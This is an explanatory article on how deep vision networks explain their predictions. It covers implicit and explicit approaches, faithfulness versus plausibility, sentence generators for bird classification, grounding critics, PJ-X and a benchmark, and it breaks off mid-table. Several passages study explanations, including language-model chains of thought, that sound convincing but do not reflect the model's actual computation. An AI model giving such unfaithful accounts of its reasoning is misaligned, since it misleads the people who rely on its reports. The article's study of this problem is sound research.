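# How deep vision networks explain their predictions in words and images: implicit and explicit approaches

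## What it means for a vision network to explain itself

A deep vision network is a program that takes an image and returns a prediction about it, such as the name of an object or the answer to a question. It computes the prediction through many layers of arithmetic whose settings are learned from examples, and neither the settings nor the intermediate numbers mean much to a person who inspects them. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), recall that earlier AI systems worked by logical inference and could provide a trace of their steps, which became the basis for explanations. Researchers working on explainable vision networks look for a substitute for that trace: a sentence, a marked region of the image or a readable intermediate result that tells a person why the network made its prediction.

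Suppose a bird classifier labels a photograph "western grebe", a water bird with a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye, and someone asks why. In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) distinguish two kinds of answer. Introspection, such as "Filter 2 has a high activation", explains how the model arrived at its output, while justification, such as "It has red eyes", explains how the visible evidence fits the output. They built a system that gives justifications, arguing that these may be more useful to people who know little about computer vision.

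The drawback of their choice is that the sentence about the red eye would read the same even if the eye had played no part in the classifier's output. A birdwatcher can quickly check that sentence against the photograph, but can't use the remark about filter 2, which does describe the classifier. Much of the later work on explanation in vision tries to produce explanations that describe the network and that people can understand.

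### The parts of the machinery

A filter is a small grid of learned weights that the network slides across the image. Filters in the early layers respond to simple shapes, and those in later layers respond to more complex structures. An activation is a number that measures a filter's response. Near the end of the network, the activations form a long list of numbers called the image features. The last layer uses them to compute a score for every possible label. In the bird classifier that Hendricks and colleagues used, the list has 8,192 entries, none with a meaning assigned by a person, and the last layer scores 200 species.

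To turn image features into a sentence, researchers of that period used a recurrent network, which writes one word at a time and carries an internal state from each word to the next. (The usual variety was the LSTM, short for "long short-term memory".) At step $t$ it takes in the image features and the words so far and computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary,

$$p(w_t \mid w_0, \dots, w_{t-1}, I),$$

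where $I$ is the image. The system draws a word from this distribution, feeds it back in, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the sentence. Training raises the probability of the words that people wrote about the same images. When the output gives reasons for a prediction, it is a natural-language explanation.

A network can also keep a separate list of features $f_i$ for each region $i$ of the image. An attention map is then a grid of weights $a_i$, one per region, with which the network pools those lists into one:

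$$v = \sum_i a_i f_i.$$

The weights usually add up to one, so a region with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing to $v$. Overlaying the map of weights on the photograph produces a bright patch, which viewers readily assume is the region that mattered for the prediction.

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering questions about an image. Trevor Darrell of the University of California, Berkeley, a co-author of the grebe paper, gives examples in the slides for the 2018 lecture *Towards Adaptive and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. One question asks whether there is a red shape above a circle. Another asks how many other things are the same size as a green matte ball. To answer it, a person would find the ball, find the objects that match it in size, and count them. Researchers who want readable steps are drawn to questions like this because the steps are fairly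 obvious in advance.

More recent systems combine these abilities in one model. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it can name the grebe, answer a question about its eye and offer reasons for both. It may also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

### Implicit and explicit approaches

Darrell named the two families of methods in passing in 2017, in the abstract of *Adaptive Deep Learning for Perception, Action, and Explanation*, a talk for a workshop on machine learning in transportation. He wrote that deep networks can be "trained or constrained" to provide explanations in natural language or in visual form, and promised models that describe and explain "using implicit and explicit approaches". He didn't define "implicit" or "explicit" there or in the abstract of a later lecture, *Adaptive Deep Learning for Perception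 and Explanation*, which repeats the wording almost unchanged. A natural reading is that "implicit" corresponds to "trained" and "explicit" to "constrained". His other material supports this reading, though neither abstract states it.

Darrell's 2018 slides come closer to a definition. He pairs explicit models with introspective ones, which offer an "interpretable internal visualization", and implicit models with justification, which he calls "post-hoc rationalization". On another slide he calls the rationalising kind "story-telling" models and contrasts them with introspective or causal ones. He uses the bird-sentence system as his example of the implicit approach and module networks as his example of the explicit one. Module networks assemble a separate small network for each step of a question, such as finding an object or counting.

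The most mechanical account comes from DARPA, the US Department of Defense research agency that funded the work. It launched a programme on explainable AI in May 2017, in which Darrell led the Berkeley team. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a programme update from that November, summarised the team's plan in two lines: explain implicit (latent) nodes by training additional deep-learning models, and explain explicit nodes through module networks. Here "implicit" and "explicit" describe the parts of the network that need explaining, whereas Darrell's slides apply them to the explaining models, but the division is the same. Gunning and Aha later wrote that Berkeley's models either present complex latent representations in understandable ways or build structures that are understandable in themselves. They also described how researchers could extend image captioning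 to explanation by training a second network to generate explanations without identifying the semantic features of the original one. The second network can write about red eyes even if nobody has established that the first one represents eyes.

In the implicit approach, the basis for the decision stays in the network's activations, and another component, usually trained for this purpose, turns it into an explanation afterwards. In the explicit approach, designers build the network so that its decision passes through intermediate results a person can read, and these results serve as the explanation.

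The meaning of "introspection" shifted slightly. In the grebe paper, it meant facts about filters that only a specialist could use. By 2018, Darrell was using "introspective" for networks whose internal workings a layperson was supposed to be able to follow. The explicit approach is still meant to report on the network, but it involves changing the network to make the report understandable.

Some systems have features of both approaches. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) distinguishes rationalisations, which justify behaviour after the fact, from introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. Its own explanations come from a trained text generator, as is typical of the implicit approach. But the generator's attention is aligned with that of the network that controls the car, and the paper calls its explanations introspective for this reason.

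Other authors use the same words for different things. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) criticises the literature for often giving one concept several names, and mentions "self-explainable" as another label for models with built-in transparency. The conflict with research on language models is more serious. In *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), reasoning is explicit when the model writes out its steps as text and implicit when the computation stays in its hidden layers. *Learning to Refine Hidden States for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the terms the same way, and gives the potential unfaithfulness of long written rationales as a reason to prefer hidden computation. By this definition any written chain of thought is explicit, but by Darrell's it would be explicit only if the answer depended on the written steps. If the model had in effect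 fixed its answer in its activations and then written steps to fit, those steps would be a rationalisation, even though they come before the answer.

"Introspection", too, has acquired a stricter sense. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the term for a model that describes some aspect of its own internal state and meets several further conditions, which *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out as a list of four:

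- The description has to be accurate.
- It has to depend causally on the state it describes, so that a change in the state would change the description.
- That influence has to stay internal, which excludes a model that infers its state by reading its own earlier output.
- The model has to represent the fact about its state internally, and may not merely translate the state into words.

An attention map would not count as introspection in this sense, because it displays a state without describing it. The causal condition is still useful for vision, because it uses an intervention to express what people usually want from an explanation.

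### Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual goal of an explanation is faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about systems that process text, but neither definition depends on text.

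An explanation of the grebe label can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose that nearly all the grebes in the training photographs were swimming, and that the classifier gives its label mainly because the picture contains open water. "It has red eyes" is then a plausible explanation, since the red eye may be plainly visible in the photograph and may be what a field guide recommends looking for. It is still unfaithful, because the classifier relied mainly on the water. "It is on open water" is faithful, but a birdwatcher would reject it as a reason because plenty of other birds swim. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu's definition, under which faithfulness concerns the model's decision process, regardless of whether the explanation supplies the right argument for the task.

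The difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one matters most when the prediction is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a Laysan albatross resting on the sea as a grebe. If the classifier relied on the water, a faithful explanation would mention it and reveal the mistake. A generator that has learned typical descriptions of grebes may instead mention a red eye, which makes the mistake look well supported. Jacovi and Goldberg's *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing about a prediction, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation faithful. The stakes are higher in their example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may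 be the worst case in that situation.

They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation only approximates the computation behind a prediction, so it loses information and will not match that computation on some inputs. Every method would therefore fail a strict standard. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. This seems right, although they leave it to the field to decide how much faithfulness is enough.

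Neither approach is faithful by definition. The weak point of the implicit approach is its training signal. Jacovi and Goldberg note that when a generator learns from explanations that people wrote, plausibility dominates and faithfulness is not guaranteed. Those people had no access to the classifier's activations, so a close match with their sentences is no evidence about those activations. The generator in the grebe paper receives the classifier's own image features along with a label, so the features that influenced the classifier could in principle influence the sentence too, but the sentence could also follow the label alone. When Hendricks and colleagues supplied the label "painted bunting" with a photograph of a cliff swallow, the generator described a red belly and a blue head, colours that were not in the picture. Given the same false label with an oriole, it mentioned red and yellow,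 which are close to the bird's real colouring, so the image had some influence as well. A reader who has only the sentence cannot tell how much of it came from the picture and how much from the label.

The weak point of the explicit approach is that the name attached to a step may not match what the step computes. For example, a grebe classifier might have to compute a score called "red eye" and choose the species using only scores of this kind. If training rewards only the right species, the score may come to rise with glare on water, which also helps to identify grebes. The explanation "because of the red eye" would then be false, even though the classifier used the score to decide. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verification. Their example is attention in text models, which some researchers had considered inherently interpretable until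 later studies cast doubt on its faithfulness.

Asking people whether the steps make sense also doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. In a study Darrell reports, users looked at a module network's text and image attention and judged whether its internal reasoning was clear to them. They rated his group's model "clear" much more often than the alternative. However, a step that is easy to follow but wrongly named could earn the same rating, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg want built-in explanations to be tested for faithfulness in the same way as explanations added afterwards.

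## Writing a sentence that justifies a classification

When they designed their bird-sentence system, Hendricks and colleagues distinguished explanations from descriptions and definitions. A description depends only on the photograph. "A large bird with a white neck, on the water" correctly describes a western grebe, but it could also describe a Laysan albatross. A definition, like a field guide entry, depends only on the species, so it is the same for every photograph of a grebe, even one in which the bird has turned its head away. They use "explanation" for a sentence that mentions features that distinguish the species and are visible in the photograph, such as the grebe's red eye.

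This requirement relates a sentence to a photograph and a species, but not to the classifier. The same omission appears in how they trained and scored the system.

### From photograph to sentence

The data consist of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, each with five sentences that people wrote about it. The writers were describing birds and had no classification to explain. Hendricks (2019), in *Visual Understanding through Natural Language*, her doctoral thesis, adds that they weren't bird experts. (Other researchers later trained generators on sentences that people had written as explanations.)

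A photograph first goes through a classifier that identifies the species correctly 84% of the time. The classifier is trained beforehand, and the sentence generator has no effect on its decisions. Hendricks notes that any off-the-shelf classifier for closely related categories would work. The generator takes the image features and predicted label from the classifier and writes its sentence with two stacked LSTMs. The lower LSTM receives the latest word, and the upper one combines the lower one's output with the image features and label to compute the probabilities for the next word.

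Once the sentence is complete, the system adds a fixed opening, such as "This is a western grebe because". The word "because" is part of the template, so it appears whether or not the features that follow influenced the label.

An ordinary captioning network does not take a class label as input. To give their generator the label as numbers, Hendricks and colleagues trained a captioning network on the bird photographs and averaged its internal state over the sentences for each species. The resulting numbers for "western grebe" roughly summarise a typical sentence about that species. The researchers expected the label to help when the picture is ambiguous. For example, if a red mark could be an eye or an eyebrow, the label helps the generator choose the likelier one. But the label can also lead the generator to mention a red eye that isn't visible in the picture.

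### The two training signals

The first training signal, the relevance loss, teaches the generator to imitate the human sentences. For a single human sentence of $T$ words it is

$$L_R = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_0, \dots, w_{t-1}, I, C),$$

where $w_0$ is a start marker, $w_1$ to $w_T$ are the words of the sentence, $I$ is the image and $C$ is the species. Training averages this over a batch of examples. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which must be a slip, since training minimises this quantity.) If the generator gives the correct next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

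This loss gives no special weight to the words that identify the species. A generator can do fairly well on it by writing that a black bird has a pointy beak, which is true of many birds. Hendricks and colleagues also point out that a single word rarely identifies a species. Neither "black" nor "red eye" narrows down the species much on its own, but a sentence about an all-black bird with a bright red eye points to the bronzed cowbird. They therefore needed a signal that scores whole sentences.

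For this they trained another LSTM, the sentence classifier, to guess the species from a sentence alone. It guesses correctly for 22% of human sentences that it hasn't encountered in training. That is low, possibly because people often write sentences that fit several species, but it is far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing among 200. They then froze this network and used its output as a reward. If $\tilde{w}$ is a sentence drawn from the generator, the reward is

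$$R_D(\tilde{w}) = p(C \mid \tilde{w}),$$

the probability that the sentence classifier assigns to the true species. The generator's weights $W$ are trained to minimise

$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{w}\sim p(w\mid I,C)}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right],$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the reward counts.

Ordinary training adjusts each weight by following the derivative of the loss, but drawing a word is a discrete choice, and the reward for a drawn sentence has no derivative with respect to $W$. A standard technique from reinforcement learning, REINFORCE, avoids the problem with the identity

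$$\nabla_W\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w})\right].$$

The right-hand side needs only the derivative of the sentence's log-probability, which the generator can supply. After drawing a sentence, training therefore changes the weights by a small step in the direction

$$\Delta W \propto \lambda R_D(\tilde{w})\,\nabla_W \log p(\tilde{w}) - \nabla_W L_R.$$

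The first term raises the probability of the sampled sentence in proportion to its reward, and the second keeps the generator's output close to the human-written sentences.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the photograph shows a bronzed cowbird and the generator can write only two sentences, each with probability 0.5. Sentence A mentions a black bird with a red eye and receives a reward of 0.60. Sentence B mentions a black bird with a pointy beak and receives 0.05. Let a single weight $\theta$ be the log-odds of A over B. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $\theta$ is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If we ignore $\lambda$ and the step size, drawing A raises $\theta$ by $0.60 \times 0.5 = 0.30$, and drawing B lowers it by $0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.025$. On average $\theta$ increases by about 0.14, so the generator gradually becomes more likely to write the sentence that mentions the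 red eye.

The sentence classifier has no access to the photograph, so A would still score 0.60 if the cowbird's eyes were hidden. Only the relevance loss connects the text to the photograph, and it does so indirectly, through what people happened to write.

### How the sentences scored

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four reduced versions, each lacking one or more of the image, the label and the reward.

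| Version | Image | Label | Reward | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank (lower is better) | Expert rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | no | no | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | no | yes | no | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation without reward | yes | yes | no | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation without label | yes | no | yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
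| Full explanation | yes | yes | yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

CIDEr measures how many word sequences a generated sentence shares with the human sentences for the same photograph, giving rare sequences more weight. The class rank is the position of the correct species when all 200 species are ordered by how similar their human sentences are to the generated sentence. For each of 91 photographs, two experienced bird watchers ranked the sentences from 1 to 5 by how well they explained the classification, and the last column gives the average rank.

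The gains on the two automatic measures are substantial. The bird watchers' preference is much weaker evidence, because there were two judges and the full system led the definition model by only 0.14 in average rank. The definition model came second even though it receives no image and so writes the same sentence for every bird of a species. The three versions that receive the label took the top three places, and the version with the reward but no label came last. The experts' preferences seem to have depended heavily on whether a model received the species label, perhaps more than on whether it received the image.

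The paper also reports that the sentence classifier recovered the species from 59.13% of the full system's sentences and 22.32% of the description model's. This comparison favours the full system because the same classifier supplied its reward during training. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this and rely mainly on the other measures. The thesis reports 54.38% and 14.74% for the same test and adds a second evaluator that played no part in training the generators. With that evaluator, the gap shrinks to two percentage points, 65.6% against 63.6%. The second evaluator also uses features from image regions, which may help it identify the species when a sentence is poor, so the full system's true advantage could be larger. But much of the original gap probably arose because the generator learned to write sentences that one particular network could classify.

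Human readers also did slightly better with the full system's sentences. Hendricks gave people a sentence and two photographs of similar species and asked which photograph the sentence belonged to. They chose correctly 56% of the time with the full system's sentences and 52% of the time with plain descriptions. Guessing would give 50%.

### What the losses leave out

Neither loss measures whether the sentence matches how the classifier made its prediction. The relevance loss compares the text with human sentences, and the reward depends on whether the text identifies the true species. The generator receives the classifier's image features and label, but not the weights of its last layer, which determine how much each feature counts towards each species. Replacing that layer with one that relied on different features but gave every photograph the same label would change the reasons for the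 predictions, yet the generator would receive the same inputs and produce each sentence with the same probability.

Two results fit this account. In the wrong-label test, the generator described a cliff swallow as having the colours of a painted bunting. In *FLEX*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019) ran the published generator on two photographs of Le Conte's sparrows. It wrote the same sentence about black streaks on the crown for both, though the streaks are visible in only one.

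They also tried to measure how closely the sentences match the classifier's reasons. They used a heatmap to find the body part that most influenced each decision, and checked whether the generated sentence contained the words people had used for that part. The 2016 generator scored 15.67, compared with 13.67 for a captioner that did not use the decision and 17.85 for their own system, which they built to follow the classifier. The generator's sentences may therefore contain a little information about the classifier, although the differences are small and the score is only as reliable as the heatmap.

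The automatic evaluation also focuses on photographs that the classifier labelled correctly, although a faithful explanation would be most useful when the classifier is wrong. Hendricks and colleagues report that the same trends hold over all photographs. In the thesis, Hendricks explains that it's unclear what the system should do when the classification is wrong.

### Checking phrases against the picture

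The invented colours were a problem even for people who wanted only a justification. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018) added a network called the phrase-critic, which checks whether the features mentioned in a sentence are present in the photograph. The phrase-critic chooses among the generator's sentences and leaves the generator itself unchanged.

The system samples 100 candidate sentences. Grammatical rules then extract the phrases that name a visible feature, such as "red beak" or "black face". For each phrase, a separate grounding model, trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, finds the best-matching region of the picture and returns a box with a score. These scores aren't comparable across body parts. A correctly located "yellow belly" may score far below a correctly located "yellow eye" because a belly has less definite edges. The phrase-critic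 therefore uses each phrase, the features of its region and its score to compute a single number for the whole sentence. The system discards candidates to which the generator assigns a low probability, which removes ungrammatical ones, and outputs the remaining sentence with the highest number.

To train the critic, Hendricks and colleagues needed sentences that are wrong about a picture in small ways. They made ten for each photograph by altering a correct sentence, for instance by changing "yellow belly" to "yellow beak". The critic learns from pairs of a correct and an altered sentence through the ranking loss

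$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; S_n - S_p + 1),$$

where $S_p$ is its score for the correct sentence and $S_n$ its score for the altered one. If the correct sentence scores 0.8 and the altered one 0.2, the loss is 0.4, so training continues to push them apart. It stops only when the correct sentence leads by at least 1.

They asked online workers whether each phrase was true of its picture, using 2,000 photographs, and counted a phrase as correct if two of three workers agreed. With the critic, 61.97% of sentences had every phrase correct, compared with 52.10% when the system simply chose the most probable sentence. (These figures come from the paper's table; its text gives 59.67% and 51.49%.) The share of correct individual phrases rose much less, from 76.64% to 77.96%. Choosing by the average of the raw grounding scores did slightly worse than not grounding at all, with 49.85% of sentences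 correct, so the trained critic is responsible for the gain.

The boxes also vary in quality. The data have no correct boxes for comparison, but they mark each body part with a point. That point fell inside the system's box 95.88% of the time for beaks and 56.72% of the time for eyes. Sometimes a box reveals the cause of an error. In one photograph, the system described a northern flicker as having a red beak because the bird was holding a red fruit.

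### Sentences about missing features

The critic can also search for phrases that don't fit the picture, so the system can answer questions like "Why isn't this a different species?" In the paper's example, the system's answer is that a cardinal is not a Vermilion Flycatcher because it does not have black wings. Hendricks and colleagues call such sentences counterfactual explanations.

To produce one, the system finds the photograph of another species that is most similar to the cardinal and generates an explanation for that bird. It scores how well each phrase in the explanation matches the cardinal, then uses a rule to negate the phrase with the lowest score, such as "black wings". This can add a distinction that an ordinary explanation misses. For example, the generator justified the label "blue-winged warbler" by citing a yellow body, black wing and pointy black beak, which would also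 fit a common yellowthroat. Adding that the bird has no black face rules out the yellowthroat.

In *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) tested the method by checking how often the supposedly missing feature appears in human descriptions of the same photograph. This happened in 7.37% of cases with the phrase-critic and in 16.26% when they picked a candidate phrase at random. The true error rates are probably higher, since people mention only some of what they see.

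A second test checked whether the chosen feature really belongs to another species by adding it to the ordinary explanation, as though the bird had it, and measuring how often the sentence classifier still recovered the right species. Accuracy fell from 54.38% to 36.62% with the critic's choice and to 39.54% with a random candidate, so using the critic made little difference here.

The word "counterfactual" suggests that the classifier's output would change if this bird had black wings. The paper doesn't test this, which would require recolouring the wings in the photograph and running the classifier again. It explains that such edits are hard to make on natural images, and compares descriptions of species instead. It also states that its text is "not meant to reflect the internal reasoning process of the neural network".

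### What a located phrase leaves open

If the grounding is correct, a box around a cardinal's black face lets a reader see that the bird has a black face and where it is. It doesn't show whether the classifier used the face. Wickramanayake and colleagues tested this on one photograph with a classifier of the same design, which was 95.83% confident that the bird was a cardinal. Covering the black cheek patch, which people use to recognise the species, lowered its confidence to 77.42%. Covering the crown lowered it to 67.31%, so the crown mattered more. The phrase-critic's sentence for its own example of a cardinal mentions a red bird, a red beak and a black face, but not the crown. Every phrase in such a sentence can be true of the picture even if the sentence omits the main reason for the label.

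Grounding may even make a wrong label more convincing. If the classifier mistakes an albatross for a grebe, the critic searches 100 sentences about grebes for the one that best fits the albatross. But even that sentence may fit badly, and a reader may notice. Hendricks tested this by showing people a photograph with the sentence and its boxes, but not the predicted species, and asking whether they would accept the classifier's decision. Half the decisions were wrong. People judged about 62% of cases correctly, compared with roughly 50% when they saw only the photograph. A mismatch between text and picture can therefore warn a reader that the label is wrong, but it doesn't show why the classifier chose that label. To explain that choice, later systems start from the classifier itself, as in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024), where the most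 influential neurons determine what the sentence is about.

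## Models trained on human explanations

Hendricks and colleagues trained their bird generator on descriptions because nobody had collected a dataset of human explanations for images. Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected two such datasets for *Multimodal Explanations*. In ACT-X, people explain how they can tell what someone in a photograph is doing, and in VQA-X they explain the answer to a question about a photograph.

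For ACT-X, annotators saw a photograph with its correct activity label and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". They had to write at least ten words and avoid naming the activity. The dataset has 18,030 photographs covering 397 activities, with three explanations for each photograph (54,090 in total).

VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question–answer pairs about 28,180 photographs. Park and colleagues avoided questions like "What is the color of the banana?" because people find it hard to explain why something looks yellow. They looked for questions that, according to earlier annotations, only people aged nine or older can answer. They also included pairs of similar photographs with different answers to the same question. For example, "Is the water calm?" might come with one picture of foaming waves and another of smooth water reflecting the sun.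 A model that has memorised one reason per question will be wrong about one of the two pictures.

The annotators knew the correct answer before they wrote their explanations, so the data contain only explanations of correct answers. Park and colleagues also asked people to outline the parts of an image that best justify the answer. They gathered 6,000 of these annotations for each dataset and used them only to evaluate models.

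### A second attention map

The model they trained on these sentences, PJ-X (for "pointing and justification"), answers first and explains afterwards. It divides the image into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and computes features $f_i$ for each cell $i$. From the image $I$ and the question $Q$ it computes an attention map $a_i$, pools the features with it, and uses the result to choose one of 3,000 common answers:

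$$v^{\text{ans}} = \sum_i a_i(I, Q)\, f_i.$$

PJ-X then takes the chosen answer $\hat{y}$ and computes another map, $b_i$, from the image, the question and the answer together:

$$v^{\text{exp}} = \sum_i b_i(I, Q, \hat{y})\, f_i.$$

The model combines $v^{\text{exp}}$ with numbers that represent the question and the answer, and an LSTM turns the combination into a sentence. ACT-X has no questions, so the model omits the question there. The user sees the sentence and the map $b$.

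PJ-X learns where to point without training on example outlines. If a human explanation mentions a hot dog, the model can predict those words more easily when $b$ selects the hot dog, so training on the explanations also improves the map.

The model needs its answer $\hat{y}$ to compute $b$, so $b$ can't have contributed to that answer. Suppose a photograph has three regions: a hot dog, a plate and a tablecloth. Someone asks "Is this a healthy meal?" and the model answers "no". Its answering map gives the regions weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and its explaining map gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The user sees a bright patch on the hot dog and reads a sentence about it, although the features behind the answer came mostly from the tablecloth. PJ-X computes $b$ partly from features that the answering model built from the image and question, so the two maps aren't entirely separate, but the training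 doesn't require them to agree.

### What the second map improved

Park and colleagues drew 1,000 correctly answered test cases from each dataset and had three judges compare each generated explanation with a human one, without knowing which was which. At least two judges rated 45.1% of PJ-X's explanations on VQA-X as good as or better than the human ones, compared with 40.1% for a version without the explaining map. On ACT-X the figures were 38.2% and 21.4%. Training on descriptions instead of explanations gave 34.5% on VQA-X and 22.9% on ACT-X, which supports the decision to collect new data.

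For all these ratings, the explainer received the correct answer as input. When it receives the model's own prediction instead, its score on the automatic measure CIDEr falls only from 73.4 to 71.3 on VQA-X, but from 58.7 to 22.0 on ACT-X. Park and colleagues take the drop on ACT-X as a sign that the explanations follow the predictions. For example, when PJ-X mistakes an activity for vacuuming, it points to an object that resembles a vacuum cleaner and writes a sentence supporting that answer.

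They also compared the maps with the human outlines using rank correlation, which is 1 when a map and the outlines put the grid cells in the same order of importance and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. On VQA-X the explaining map scores 0.34 and the answering model's own map 0.22. On ACT-X the explaining map scores 0.39 and the answering map 0.01. A second measure is how much weight one would have to move, and how far, to turn a map into the human one, so lower scores are better. On ACT-X the answering map scores 4.78, which is worse than the 3.25 for a map that gives every cell the same weight, while the explaining map scores 2.54.

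Park and colleagues conclude that learning to write explanations helps a model locate the evidence, and it does help the model find what people regard as evidence. But the attention map shown to the user is different from the one that produced the answer, and the displayed map matches human pointing more closely. An activity classifier therefore appears to attend to the regions a person would point to, even though the attention it uses to classify bears almost no relation to human pointing. Researchers dispute how much any attention map reveals about a network's reasons, but the answering map was at least used to compute the answer.

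A further test might seem to show that PJ-X's explanations reveal something about the model. People saw an image, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, but not the model's answer, and guessed whether the model had answered correctly. It had done so in half the cases. Without an explanation, people guessed correctly 57.5% of the time on VQA-X and 51.5% on ACT-X. With PJ-X's sentence and map, they guessed correctly 70.0% and 80.5% of the time.

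This is probably because an explanation reveals the model's hidden answer. If the correct label is "mowing lawn" and the explanation mentions a vacuum cleaner, the reader can infer that the model was wrong. A generator could have the same effect by writing a typical reason for the predicted label, using nothing else from the classifier. The test also gave readers the correct answer, which people who rely on such a system usually don't have.

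### Tying the words to the regions the answer used

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, called PJ-X's explanations post-hoc justification and tried to connect the explainer more closely to the answering model. Their answering model separates the picture into up to 80 objects and scales each object's features by an attention weight. The explainer works from these scaled features, so it receives almost no information about an object whose weight is near zero. Wu and Mooney froze the answering model before training the explainer, so the explanations can't alter the answers.

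Since an annotator may cite something that the network ignored, Wu and Mooney also filtered the human sentences. They used Grad-CAM, a method that uses derivatives to estimate how much each object contributed to an output. They apply it to the score $s$ of the predicted answer, and also to the probability that the explainer assigns to a human sentence $y$. Each application produces a list of contributions $g$, one per object. The faithfulness score of the sentence is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

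$$S_f(y) = \cos\big(g(s),\; g(\log p(y))\big).$$

In an invented example, two objects, a surfer and a wave, contribute 0.9 and 0.1 to the answer "surfing". A sentence whose probability depends on them in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.99, while one with the proportions 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.22. The threshold is 0.3, so training uses the sentence about the surfer and drops the one about the wave. An additional loss, $1 - S_f$, pushes the explainer to rely on the same objects as the answer.

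Wu and Mooney could not trace about 30% of the human explanations to objects that contributed strongly to the answer. They point out that the sentences could be at fault, or the explainer may have failed to learn which objects the words refer to. They also dropped every example that the answering model got wrong, because VQA-X explains only correct answers. About 15,000 of 29,000 explanations remained.

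The finished system links words in its explanations to objects in the picture. As it writes each word, a small gate estimates whether the word comes from the picture or from habits of language. If a common noun seems to come from the picture, the system adds a coloured link to the object with the highest attention weight, as long as that weight is large enough. Explanations have 1.6 linked words on average. Online workers judged whether the highlighted regions support the answer and whether the links are right, and about 70% of their ratings on each question were positive.

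With the filtered sentences and the additional loss, Wu and Mooney's system reached a CIDEr score of 86.7, compared with 71.3 for PJ-X and 83.4 for their own model trained on 15,000 randomly selected sentences. They suggest that building explanations to reflect the answering process can bring the explanations closer to human ones than direct imitation does. That holds only when the amount of data is equal, since the same model trained on all 29,000 sentences without the filter scored 88.8, and its highlighted regions were also closer to the human outlines. On Wu and Mooney's own measures of faithfulness, the filtered model beat the one trained on a random selection.

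The method has much less control over what a sentence claims about objects than over which objects it draws on. If the answering model recognised surfing from the man's wetsuit, a sentence about his stance on the board could still pass the filter, because both features belong to the same object.

### A benchmark for explanations

Researchers had been evaluating their models on different data and asking judges different questions, so nobody could compare the results. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) set up a common benchmark in *e-ViL*. It includes VQA-X, but they considered that dataset too small and too easy, so they added two larger ones. In VQA-X, for example, someone who knows that the answer is "surfing" can guess the explanation "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" without seeing the picture.

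Each item in e-SNLI-VE pairs a photograph with a statement. The model predicts whether the photograph supports the statement (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The explanations come from an earlier text dataset, in which people compared the statement with a caption. Kayser and colleagues attached these explanations to the captioned photographs. This caused errors, because a photograph usually shows more than its caption mentions. For example, the caption "A man and woman getting married" leaves open whether the couple are inside a church, but the photograph shows an outdoor wedding.

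A manual check of 535 items showed that 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong and 36% of the explanations were of low quality. Workers relabeled the neutral items in the validation and test sets and wrote new explanations for them, while automatic filters were used to clean the training set. The final dataset has 430,796 items, which made it the largest of its kind. The explanations in the training set were still written by people who judged a caption.

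Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) consists of questions about film stills. In its original form, a model chooses among four answers and then among four explanations. For the benchmark, Kayser and colleagues changed the task so that the model writes the explanation instead of choosing one. Their version has about 239,000 items. One question asks what would happen if one person gave another a bottle of wine. The human explanation is that the second person looks sad and that sad people tend to drink too much, which no region of the image shows.

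Judges first answer the question themselves. They then see an explanation and decide whether it justifies the answer, choosing "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" or "no", which count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Only explanations of correct answers count toward this rating. The overall score is the rating multiplied by the model's accuracy, so every explanation of a wrong answer in effect counts as 0.

Kayser and colleagues compared four models, including FME, RVT and their own model, e-UG. FME is their reimplementation of Wu and Mooney's model. RVT, by Marasović and colleagues, uses the language model GPT-2 to write the explanation. e-UG combines GPT-2 with UNITER, a network that processes words and image regions together.

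| Model | What the explainer receives from the image | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | Features selected by its own attention map | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 59.2 |
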